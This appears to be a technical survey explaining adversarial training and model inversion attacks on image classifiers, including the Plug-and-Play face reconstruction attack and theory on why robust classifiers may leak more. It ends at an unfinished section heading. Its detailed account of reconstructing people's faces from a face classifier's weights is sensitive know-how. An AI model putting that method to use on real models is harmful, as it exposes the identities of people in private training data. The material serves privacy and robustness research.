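# Adversarial Robustness and Vulnerability to Model Inversion

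## Adversarial training, model inversion and how leakage is scored

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its predictions steady when someone makes small, malicious changes to its inputs. Model inversion is an attack on privacy in which someone with access to a trained model uses it to reconstruct what its training data, or one class within that data, looks like. Researchers long treated these as separate problems, until *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) connected them by reporting that adversarial training, the usual way to make an image classifier robust, also makes the classifier easier to invert.

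### Classifiers and input gradients

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, a color image holds 150,528 values, three per pixel. The raw number for a class is its logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

yₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

Here oₖ is the logit of class k and yₖ is its score. If a classifier for three people returns the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph, the scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

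Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score. If the photograph above shows the first person, the loss is 0.41. The loss approaches zero as the score approaches 1, and grows without limit as the score falls toward 0. A training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

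The same calculation works when the weights are held fixed and the pixels vary. It gives the input gradient, a list with one entry per pixel value that shows which direction of change in the pixels most quickly changes the loss or a chosen logit. Anyone who has the weights can compute it, and an attack that relies on this access is called a white-box attack. Attacks that fool a classifier and attacks that invert one both follow this gradient, but they differ in which image they start from and how far they change it.

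### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The simplest way to make one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It shifts each pixel value by a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget, using the sign of the matching entry in the input gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. The loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values, so small changes across 150,528 entries can add up to a large increase.

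Adversarial training makes the model learn from such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

In the formula, x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's perturbation, θ is the weights and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause on this image within the budget ε. E averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make the average as low as possible. With ε set to zero, the formula becomes ordinary training. The formula is appealing because a low worst-case loss on an image is a guarantee. If that loss stays below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the correct class keeps a score above one half whatever the attacker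 does within the budget.

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step recipe in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

For each training image, the loop runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
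3. Move every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss at the final point, still with the original label, and update the weights to lower it.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven attack steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale that budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is common throughout this literature. Because seven attack steps precede every weight update, this method needs about eight times the gradient computation of ordinary training.

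Step 6 changes the weights, which also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that the step should work. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, shows that for smooth enough functions, a step that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, and the loop finds only an approximate maximum, so the argument for the method is partly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a single image, the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that a gradient-based attacker could seldom find a much worse perturbation than the loop does. Training on the one-step attack takes less computation, but networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget remained vulnerable to the multi-step attack, even though they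 learned to resist the one-step attack.

### Inversion through pixels and through image generators

The first model inversion attack used a linear model for personalized medicine to infer patients' genetic information. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to other kinds of models, including face recognition models. Its attack recovered recognizable images of a person's face using only the person's name and access to the model.

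The early attacks on image models search directly over pixels. In the version that Mejia and colleagues used, the attacker starts from a uniform gray image, with every pixel value at 128 out of 255, and picks a class. The attacker computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels, adds a multiple of it to the image, clips the values to the valid range, and repeats:

Xₜ₊₁ = clip(Xₜ + η · G)

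G is the gradient and η is the step size. This loop is nearly the same as the one in adversarial training, except that it starts from a blank image instead of a photograph, moves the image toward a chosen class, and doesn't limit how far the image can move from its starting point. Mejia and colleagues adapted a coarse-to-fine variant from Google's DeepDream technique. It shrinks the image, optimizes it, enlarges it by a factor of two and optimizes it again, so that broad shapes settle before fine detail appears.

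Searching over pixels can raise a class's logit without making the image recognizable. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids resemble photographs, and nothing in the update rule favors them. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) judged that earlier attempts on neural networks had produced nothing convincing. They proposed searching only among realistic images, which has since become the standard remedy.

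The attacker uses an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the code, into a realistic picture. The attacker trains it on public images, usually against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. To invert a classifier, the attacker feeds a code to the generator, feeds the resulting picture to the target classifier, and computes the loss for the chosen class. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the generator to the code, which is the only part the attacker updates. If the generator produces faces, almost any code yields a face, so the attack becomes a search for the right face. Zhang and colleagues also penalized pictures that the discriminator rated as unrealistic.

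Several later attacks tailored the generator or the search to each new target, which made them slow and specific to one model. Most also worked only on small images and needed the attacker's public images to closely resemble the private ones.

### The Plug-and-Play Attack

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that reuses a ready-made generator against any classifier of the same kind of image. It has become the usual benchmark for inversion of high-resolution face classifiers. For faces, the generator is StyleGAN2, trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits. The usual targets are classifiers trained on FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 actors and actresses, or on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, another celebrity collection.

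The first part of StyleGAN2 maps a random draw to an intermediate code, and the second generates an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from that code. The attack works on the intermediate code, a vector of 512 numbers in which facial features are less entangled than in the random draw.

**Sampling.** The attacker draws 2,000 random codes (5,000 for CelebA, which has more classes) and renders each as a face. The attacker then crops and resizes each picture for the target classifier and records the scores the classifier gives the picture and its mirror image for every class. For each person under attack, the attacker keeps the 200 codes with the highest average score for that person. These faces need not look much like the target, but they are better starting points than random faces.

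The attacker then optimizes each of the 200 codes by gradient steps, with 50 rounds for FaceScrub. In each round, the generator produces a face from the code, a random crop removes up to a tenth of the image, the classifier scores the rest, and the attacker uses the gradient to update the code. The crops keep the search from settling on an image that scores well only in one exact alignment.

The choice of loss matters here. Under cross-entropy the gradient with respect to the target's logit is y − 1, where y is the target's current score. At a score of 0.5 that pull has a size of 0.5, and at 0.99 it has shrunk to 0.01. Since a code can reach a high score while the face still has the wrong features, the search stalls too early. Struppek and colleagues substitute the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

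d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] )

The vector u is the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is the ideal answer, with 0.9999 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. As the length of u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so distances change very fast and the gradient stays large even when the score is already high.

By this point, the target classifier gives nearly all 200 pictures a score close to 1.0, including some that look nothing like the person, and the attacker has no photograph to check them against. To choose among them, the attacker cuts 100 random patches from each picture, each covering 50 to 90 percent of its area, stretches them slightly, and averages the target's scores on the patches. A picture that exploits a quirk of the classifier tends to lose its high score, while one that shows the person's real features tends to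 keep it. The attack outputs the 50 pictures with the highest averages.

All of this assumes a moderately well-equipped attacker who has the target's weights, whether from a hack, a leak or a dishonest cloud provider. They also have public images of the right general kind, or a generator that someone else trained on such images, and know roughly how the private photographs were framed and sized. The attacker doesn't need names or pictures of the people in the training set. Struppek and colleagues took about five minutes on one data-center graphics card to produce 200 candidates for a class. At that rate, covering all 530 people in FaceScrub would take just under two days. Other attacks need only a model's answers to queries, but Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, note that researchers have tested these mainly on low-resolution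 images.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) deliberately use a strong attacker in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* because they treat a measured reconstruction rate as a lower bound on what a model exposes. A successful attack shows that the model exposed the information, but an attack can fail either because the model is private or because the attack was poor.

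### What counts as leakage

The word "leakage" covers three different things in this literature, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The Plug-and-Play Attack is designed to create a new, recognizable image of a class, with the features that the class's training images share. It is not meant to reproduce any particular photograph, and usually it could not. For example, the StyleGAN2 generator produces a whole head against a background, while FaceScrub's images are mostly tight crops of the face.

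Recovering a copy of one training image is a stronger result, since it would also reveal the pose, lighting, clothes and anything else in the frame. Attackers more typically attempt this with gradient inversion, in which they see the updates that a user's device sends during collaborative training and try to reconstruct the images used to compute them.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines the problem as deciding, given a data record and the ability to query a model, whether the record was in the model's training set. The attacker already has the record, so there is nothing to reconstruct, and the harm comes from learning that the record was used for training. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with some illness, an attacker who learns that a person's scan was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis.

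How much a class likeness matters depends on what the classes are. CIFAR-10's class "bird" pools thousands of photographs of different birds, and an attacker learns nothing about any of them from a generic bird. In a face classifier, each class is one person, and the photographs in it share that person's face. Struppek and colleagues give the example of a phone that unlocks by facial recognition. If a thief obtains the model from the phone with no name attached, a successful inversion yields a portrait of the owner that may be good enough to identify them, even though no original photograph ever left the device.

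### Scoring reconstructions and robustness

Researchers measure the attack's success with a separate classifier, the evaluator, because the attack has already driven up the target classifier's scores. They train the evaluator on the same private photographs, usually with a different design from the target, Inception-v3. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions for which the evaluator's top prediction is the targeted person. Random guessing on FaceScrub would score about 0.2 percent. Some papers also report top-five accuracy, which counts a reconstruction as a success if the targeted person is among the evaluator's top five predictions.

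An evaluator stands in for a human observer, but it can identify a person from patterns no human would notice, or miss a resemblance a human would see at once. Smith and colleagues therefore score each reconstruction a second time with a robust evaluator, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 network. The two evaluators sometimes give very different scores to the same reconstructions.

Face-embedding distance measures how close a reconstruction is to the targeted person's photographs, rather than who comes first in a ranking. It uses FaceNet, a face-recognition network that converts any face into a list of numbers such that photographs of the same person land close together. The researcher measures the distance from a reconstruction to each of the targeted person's training photographs, keeps the smallest, and averages over all reconstructions. Lower values mean more leakage. Struppek and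 colleagues give baselines of 0.63 for FaceScrub's own photographs and 0.66 for CelebA's. Comparisons are safest within a single paper, since Struppek and colleagues define their feature distances as squared and Torp and colleagues describe an unsquared one. FaceNet is itself a neural network with its own biases, so this metric provides additional evidence of leakage rather than ground truth.

Both metrics need some adaptation for pictures of birds and trucks. For CIFAR-10, Mejia and colleagues found the training image whose internal features in the target model best matched the reconstruction's, then measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two.

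Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest tested perturbation within a given budget. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, one that raises the loss and one that steers the image toward particular wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square, uses random search instead of gradients, which helps to catch models that seem robust only because their gradients are uninformative. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single one. It is still an upper bound on true robustness, since another attack might succeed where these four failed.

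The perturbation budget has to suit the models being compared. At 0.031, classifiers without adversarial training all score zero or close to it, so they can't be usefully compared. Torp and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. All three budgets are smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image file (1/255, or about 0.004), so an attacker could not save such a perturbation in that format. At these budgets, the test mainly measures how much a classifier depends on patterns too faint for anyone to see, and is less useful as a model of a realistic threat.

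## Theory: why a robust classifier should be easier to invert

The theoretical argument that robustness makes inversion easier has four steps, and some have much better support than others.

1. Standard classifiers use some patterns that a person would recognize and others too faint for anyone to notice. Experiments support this, though researchers dispute how cleanly the two separate.
2. Adversarial training suppresses the faint patterns. Researchers have proved this for simple statistical models, and experiments on deep networks fit it.
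3. Once the faint patterns are suppressed, the input gradient looks like recognizable features. Researchers have observed this repeatedly, but the proofs cover only special cases.
4. An attacker who follows such a gradient gets a more recognizable reconstruction. This is a conjecture, and only attacks on real models can test it.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave formal definitions of the two sorts of pattern. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

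E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is a robust feature if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst change that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter the images slightly so that the feature, on average, points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards features only for helping to predict the label, so a standard classifier uses both robust features and non-robust ones, whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse by perturbing the input. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features, so the classifier learns to rely on them less.

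To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a new class at random, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier choose that class, and changed the label to match. A person would see a normal picture of a dog labeled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures got the right class for 63.3 percent of ordinary, correctly labeled test images. Random guessing would score 10 percent, and a classifier trained on the original data scored 95.3 percent. The perturbations were almost the only connection between the pictures and their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of those classes.

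The perturbations may also have carried slight traces of visible features. A harder version of the experiment controls for this by giving every image of a class the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible features would then give wrong answers at test time, but the new classifier still scored 43.7 percent.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to inversion. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network computed matching features for the two. The resulting pictures resembled the training images. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network, the results still looked more like the unrelated starting images. An ordinary classifier trained on the first set of pictures was fairly robust, although it was trained without adversarial examples. Classifiers trained on the second set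 were accurate but had almost no robustness. An inversion attacker has a harder task than this, because they don't have the features of a real training image to match.

Not everyone accepts this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness: whether a network can learn good representations from non-robust features alone.

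*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises the objection that matters most for inversion. It hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognizable ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a standard model's gradient already contains some recognizable structure, and adversarial training changes the proportion of that structure rather than replacing one kind of content with another.

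### A worked example

A small example shows how adversarial training removes non-robust features and how this changes the gradient. It is a variant of a model with one strong feature and many weak ones from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

In this example, each image has 101 pixels and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. One visible pixel has mean y, and 100 faint pixels each have mean 0.2y. Every pixel also has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, and predicts its sign.

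**The standard classifier.** Write μ for the list of means in class +1, which is (1, 0.2, …, 0.2). The quantity y(w · x) is positive when the prediction is correct. It follows a bell curve with mean w · μ and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. So

accuracy = Φ( w · μ / ‖w‖ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The ratio is largest when w points in the same direction as μ, so the best weights are proportional to the means. The ratio then equals the length of μ:

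√(1² + 100 × 0.2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

Since Φ(2.24) is 0.987, the standard classifier is right 98.7 percent of the time.

The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. The visible pixel contributes 1² = 1 to the squared length of that vector, and the faint pixels contribute 100 × 0.2² = 4. So the faint pixels account for 80 percent of the squared length.

**The attack.** Now let an attacker shift each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. The worst attack moves every pixel against its weight, which lowers y(w · x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁:

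robust accuracy = Φ( (w · μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖ )

For the standard weights, w · μ is 5 and ‖w‖₁ is 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21. The attacker subtracts 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 from w · μ, leaving −0.25. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ ≈ 2.24 gives about −0.11, so the robust accuracy is Φ(−0.11), or 45.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. The attack moves the mean of each faint pixel in class +1 from 0.2 to −0.05, so these pixels are non-robust features in the sense defined above. The visible pixel is a robust feature because its mean stays positive, falling only from 1 to 0.75.

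**The robust classifier.** If no weight is negative, the numerator in the last formula is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) over all pixels. This is the original problem again, with every mean reduced by ε. A pixel whose reduced mean is negative can only do harm, so its best weight is zero:

wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

The visible pixel gets a weight of 0.75, and the faint pixels get a weight of zero because 0.2 is less than 0.25. With only the visible pixel in use, accuracy on ordinary images is Φ(1), or 84.1 percent, and robust accuracy is Φ(0.75), or 77.3 percent. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by almost 32 points.

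*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves this cutoff rule for the best linear classifier when two classes have this kind of bell-curve noise. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) derives the same result for any number of strong and weak features, provided ε lies between their means. A nonlinear classifier wouldn't do better, since *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that the best robust classifier for such data is linear.

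The loss of accuracy also occurs with other numbers. In Tsipras and colleagues' version, the strong feature has the correct sign 95 percent of the time. They proved that any classifier with at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary data has a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent when ε is at least twice the mean of the weak features. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, much as the cutoff rule predicts.

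Suppose an attacker inverts both classifiers by starting from a blank image and repeatedly adding the gradient for class +1. The robust classifier's gradient changes only the visible pixel. The standard classifier's gradient also raises each faint pixel by 0.2 for every 1 it adds to the visible pixel, and most of the squared change is in the faint pixels, where nobody would notice it.

The robust classifier therefore contains fewer features in total. The standard classifier's gradient points exactly along the true class means, while the cosine of the angle between the robust classifier's gradient and those means is only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the standard classifier would leak more by a pixel-by-pixel measure. The robust classifier is easier to invert only in the sense that the result is visible to a person, which is one reason the choice of score matters so much in this field.

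The features of adversarially trained deep networks are also easier to invert, which is puzzling because a good classifier should keep only the minimum information it needs for its task. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) address this puzzle in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They report that adversarial training reduces the information that a network's internal features carry about the input, as measured by Fisher information, and give a theoretical argument for why the features can still be easier to invert.

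In this example, an attacker can recover a class average but not individual training images, because the weights depend on the images only through the class means. Two training sets with no images in common would produce the same classifier if their class means matched, so no attack on the weights could tell which set was used. Deep networks can memorize individual examples in ways that this classifier can't, but that would be a separate mechanism, and the argument so far does not imply that adversarial training strengthens it.

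### Perceptually aligned gradients

The example assumes that the pixels with large means are the ones people can see. For photographs, people have to check this by eye. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of several networks as images, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed edges and other parts of the object.

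They then attacked the networks with much larger perturbations than they had used in training. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they trained with perturbations of total length 1 and attacked with perturbations of length 40. The attack on a standard network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph, while the result of attacking a robust network could often pass for a picture of a different class. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient toward a class adds features that people associate with that class.

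Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether following a robust classifier's gradient produces recognizable features only when the robustness comes from adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing instead, which adds random noise to an image many times and averages the classifier's scores over the noisy copies. They applied it to an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images and found that following the smoothed classifier's gradient also produced recognizable features of the target class. More noise makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, and it tended to produce a single coherent object rather than fragments scattered across the image.

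Kaur and colleagues also generated images with a procedure that closely resembles early model inversion. The results looked like members of the target class but often lacked overall coherence. Their solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. However, they drew each starting point from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the target class, which gave the search rough colors and shapes that an inversion attacker might not have. They also left the cause of the alignment open.

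Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of the effect for a simple case, through a mechanism that the 101-pixel example leaves out because all its pixels are equally noisy. When the noise differs between pixels and is independent, a standard classifier's best weight for a pixel is the pixel's mean divided by its variance, so a pixel with very little noise gets a large weight even if the classes hardly differ there.

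If one pixel has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, their standard weights are 1 and 10. The second pixel then accounts for 99 percent of the squared gradient, although the difference between the classes is ten times smaller there.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that robust training leaves the estimated means alone but inflates the variances. For a pixel with true variance s, the robust estimate is

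s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. (The budget here limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, and the result is for a slightly relaxed form of the problem.) With λ = 10, the variance of the first pixel rises only from 1 to 1.19, but that of the second rises from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and the second pixel's share of the squared gradient drops from 99 to 43 percent. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Moving along the robust gradient changes an image of one class into something much more like the average of the other.

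The theorem is more limited than this illustration. It shows only that the worst case over all possible class means is better for the robust classifier, so the gradient may not improve at all for a particular pair of classes. The result also concerns a linear classifier, so it can't by itself explain what happens in a deep network.

### Off-manifold robustness

A more general explanation is geometric. Real photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel grids. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface and produce another plausible photograph, such as the same face with a slightly wider smile. The directions of these changes at a given photograph form a flat space called the tangent space. Most other changes lead off the surface, toward images that look like static.

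Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to define off-manifold robustness. They add random noise u to an image and measure how much the model's output f changes. Then they keep only the part of the noise that points off the manifold and measure again. A model is off-manifold robust if this ratio is small:

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

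They also define how well a gradient aligns with the manifold, using the share of its squared length that points off it:

‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Here P is the projection onto the tangent space, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the surface.

The two ratios are provably equal when the noise is very small. A small change u to the input changes the output by about ∇f · u. For random noise of variance σ², the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold noise remains, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing this average by the previous one cancels σ² and leaves the second ratio. A model's output is therefore insensitive to small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

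The remaining claim is that adversarial training produces models of this kind, and the support for it is empirical. The usual robustness methods penalize sensitivity equally in every direction, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why a model would become less sensitive off the manifold than along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss explains the difference. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, such as those that turn a cat into a dog. Responding to off-manifold changes doesn't help it classify real data, so training can remove that sensitivity without increasing the classification loss.

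They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with three robustness methods, each at many strengths, and using another network to estimate the manifold. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As the training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity barely changed. Past a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

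Srinivas and colleagues measured how recognizable the gradients were by comparing them with gradients from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which changes make a noisy picture more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. If recognizable gradients make inversion easier, leakage should follow the same pattern, and the most robust model would not necessarily leak the most.

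Their theory also separates the signal, the parts of an image that carry information about its class, from the parts that don't, such as a background equally likely behind cats and dogs. They prove that the best possible classifier, one with complete knowledge of how images and labels arise, has gradients that lie entirely within the signal. They hypothesize that gradients look recognizable to people exactly when they lie within the signal. In one test, they added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distraction. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

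The geometric account and that of Ilyas and colleagues differ on what adversarial training removes. In the worked example, the faint pixels are real evidence about the class, so the best possible classifier uses them, and ignoring them lowers accuracy. In the geometric account, the noise in a standard gradient mostly comes from sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images, so up to a point a classifier can lose that sensitivity without losing accuracy. The mislabeled CIFAR-10 experiment supports the account of Ilyas and colleagues, while the sensitivity measurements support the geometric one. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, and both make the gradient more recognizable, so the argument about inversion doesn't depend on which is more important.

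### Whether aligned gradients produce robustness

If robustness and recognizable gradients were two aspects of one property, training for either should produce the other. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested whether training for recognizable gradients produces robustness. They trained classifiers on ordinary images only and added a penalty that grew with the angle between the classifier's input gradients and a set of target gradients. In their most successful version, the target gradients came from a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test of robustness.

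| Training method | Ordinary images | Attack with ε = 8/255 per pixel | Attack with total length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned gradients, no adversarial examples | 78.6% | 24.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel budget | 82.5% | 37.6% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial training, total-length budget | 86.8% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

Gradient alignment alone made a classifier with no robustness nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one on the last test. Even when the penalty pointed every gradient toward a single, arbitrary training image of the relevant class, the classifier still scored 13.5 percent against the per-pixel attack. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment reached 43.5 percent robust accuracy at a per-pixel budget of 4/255, compared with 28.3 percent for adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues also varied the strength of the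 penalty and found that the classifiers with more recognizable gradients were more robust.

This result suggests that a classifier with recognizable gradients will tend to be robust. The converse matters more for privacy, because a designer who wants both robustness and privacy needs to know whether a robust classifier must have recognizable gradients. An experiment that starts from the gradients can't settle that. The evidence for the converse comes from repeated observations of aligned gradients in robust networks and from proofs for simple models.

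### What an image generator does to the gradient

So far the attacker has been free to change any pixel. Modern attacks instead search through an image generator, and *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects the gradient.

Call the attacker's code z, the generator G and the resulting picture x = G(z). Let J be the generator's table of sensitivities (its Jacobian), which records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. To update the code, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, that is

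∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

The attacker then moves the code a small step η against this gradient. The picture changes by approximately

−η J Jᵀ ∇ₓL

Whatever the pixel gradient ∇ₓL was, this change is a combination of the columns of J, which are the directions in which the generator can move the picture. They span the tangent space of the generator manifold, the surface of all pictures the generator can produce. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to that space, so the generator filters out the static that ruins a direct search over pixels. This follows from calculus for any smooth generator and small enough steps, however the classifier was trained.

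Multiplying by J Jᵀ also stretches some directions more than others, depending on how strongly the code affects them. To measure alignment without this distortion, Peng and colleagues use the ordinary projection P onto the same tangent space, and define the alignment score as

alignment score = ‖P ∇ₓL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖

This score is the share of the gradient's length that lies in directions the generator can follow. It equals the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto those directions, so it runs from 0 to 1. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a generator that can change only the first pixel, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

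For a code of k numbers and a picture of d pixel values, a completely random gradient scores about √(k/d). With StyleGAN2's 512 numbers and 150,528 pixel values, that is about 0.058. Peng and colleagues found that a standard face classifier's gradients scored only slightly above this baseline during the Plug-and-Play Attack. The scores stayed low throughout the search, even as the classifier's confidence in the target rose. Attack accuracy still reached 86 percent against the same type of classifier on CelebA, so a very small usable share of the gradient is evidently enough for a good reconstruction.

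In the worked example, suppose a generator can change only the visible pixel. The standard classifier then has an alignment score of √0.2, or about 0.45, and the robust classifier has a score of 1. But after the projection, both gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size, which the attacker can correct by changing the step size. In this idealized case, the generator removes the robust classifier's entire advantage. On this reasoning, adversarial training should make less difference to generator-based attacks than to searches over pixels.

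Robustness could still make some difference, because a real generator doesn't filter out gradient noise perfectly. Some of the noise in a standard classifier's gradient lies along the generator manifold, where it can push the search in unhelpful directions. The generator may also reproduce some faint patterns, which would let the search raise the classifier's score without improving the likeness. Peng and colleagues propose that models become more vulnerable as their alignment scores rise. When they trained classifiers for higher alignment, vulnerability increased up to a point and then fell.

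The argument from robustness to this kind of vulnerability needs one more step, because the theories refer to different surfaces. The data manifold contains the kind of images the classifier was trained on, and Srinivas and colleagues' results concern the signal within those images. The generator manifold depends on the attacker's public images and the generator's design, so it would change with a different generator. For a face classifier, the two surfaces should overlap a good deal, but not completely. A generator can vary the background behind a head, which tells the classifier little about who the person is, and it may be unable to draw a scar that identifies someone in the private photographs.

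Peng and colleagues face this gap in their own method because they can't measure alignment with a future attacker's generator during training. They instead estimate the data manifold with part of Stable Diffusion, a public image model, and check afterward that alignment with the generator has also risen. For adversarial training, the corresponding link is still a conjecture. Smith and colleagues point out that the two notions of alignment differ and suggest only that they may share a cause: a classifier whose gradients concentrate on meaningful, on-manifold directions may be both harder to fool and easier to invert.

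## Side-by-side reconstructions from standard and adversarially trained classifiers

Mejia and colleagues tested the conjecture by running the same attacks on standard and adversarially trained classifiers and comparing the reconstructed images. They used CIFAR-10, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* had earlier tried the attack of Fredrikson and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network and produced no recognizable images.

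### Three attacks on three classifiers

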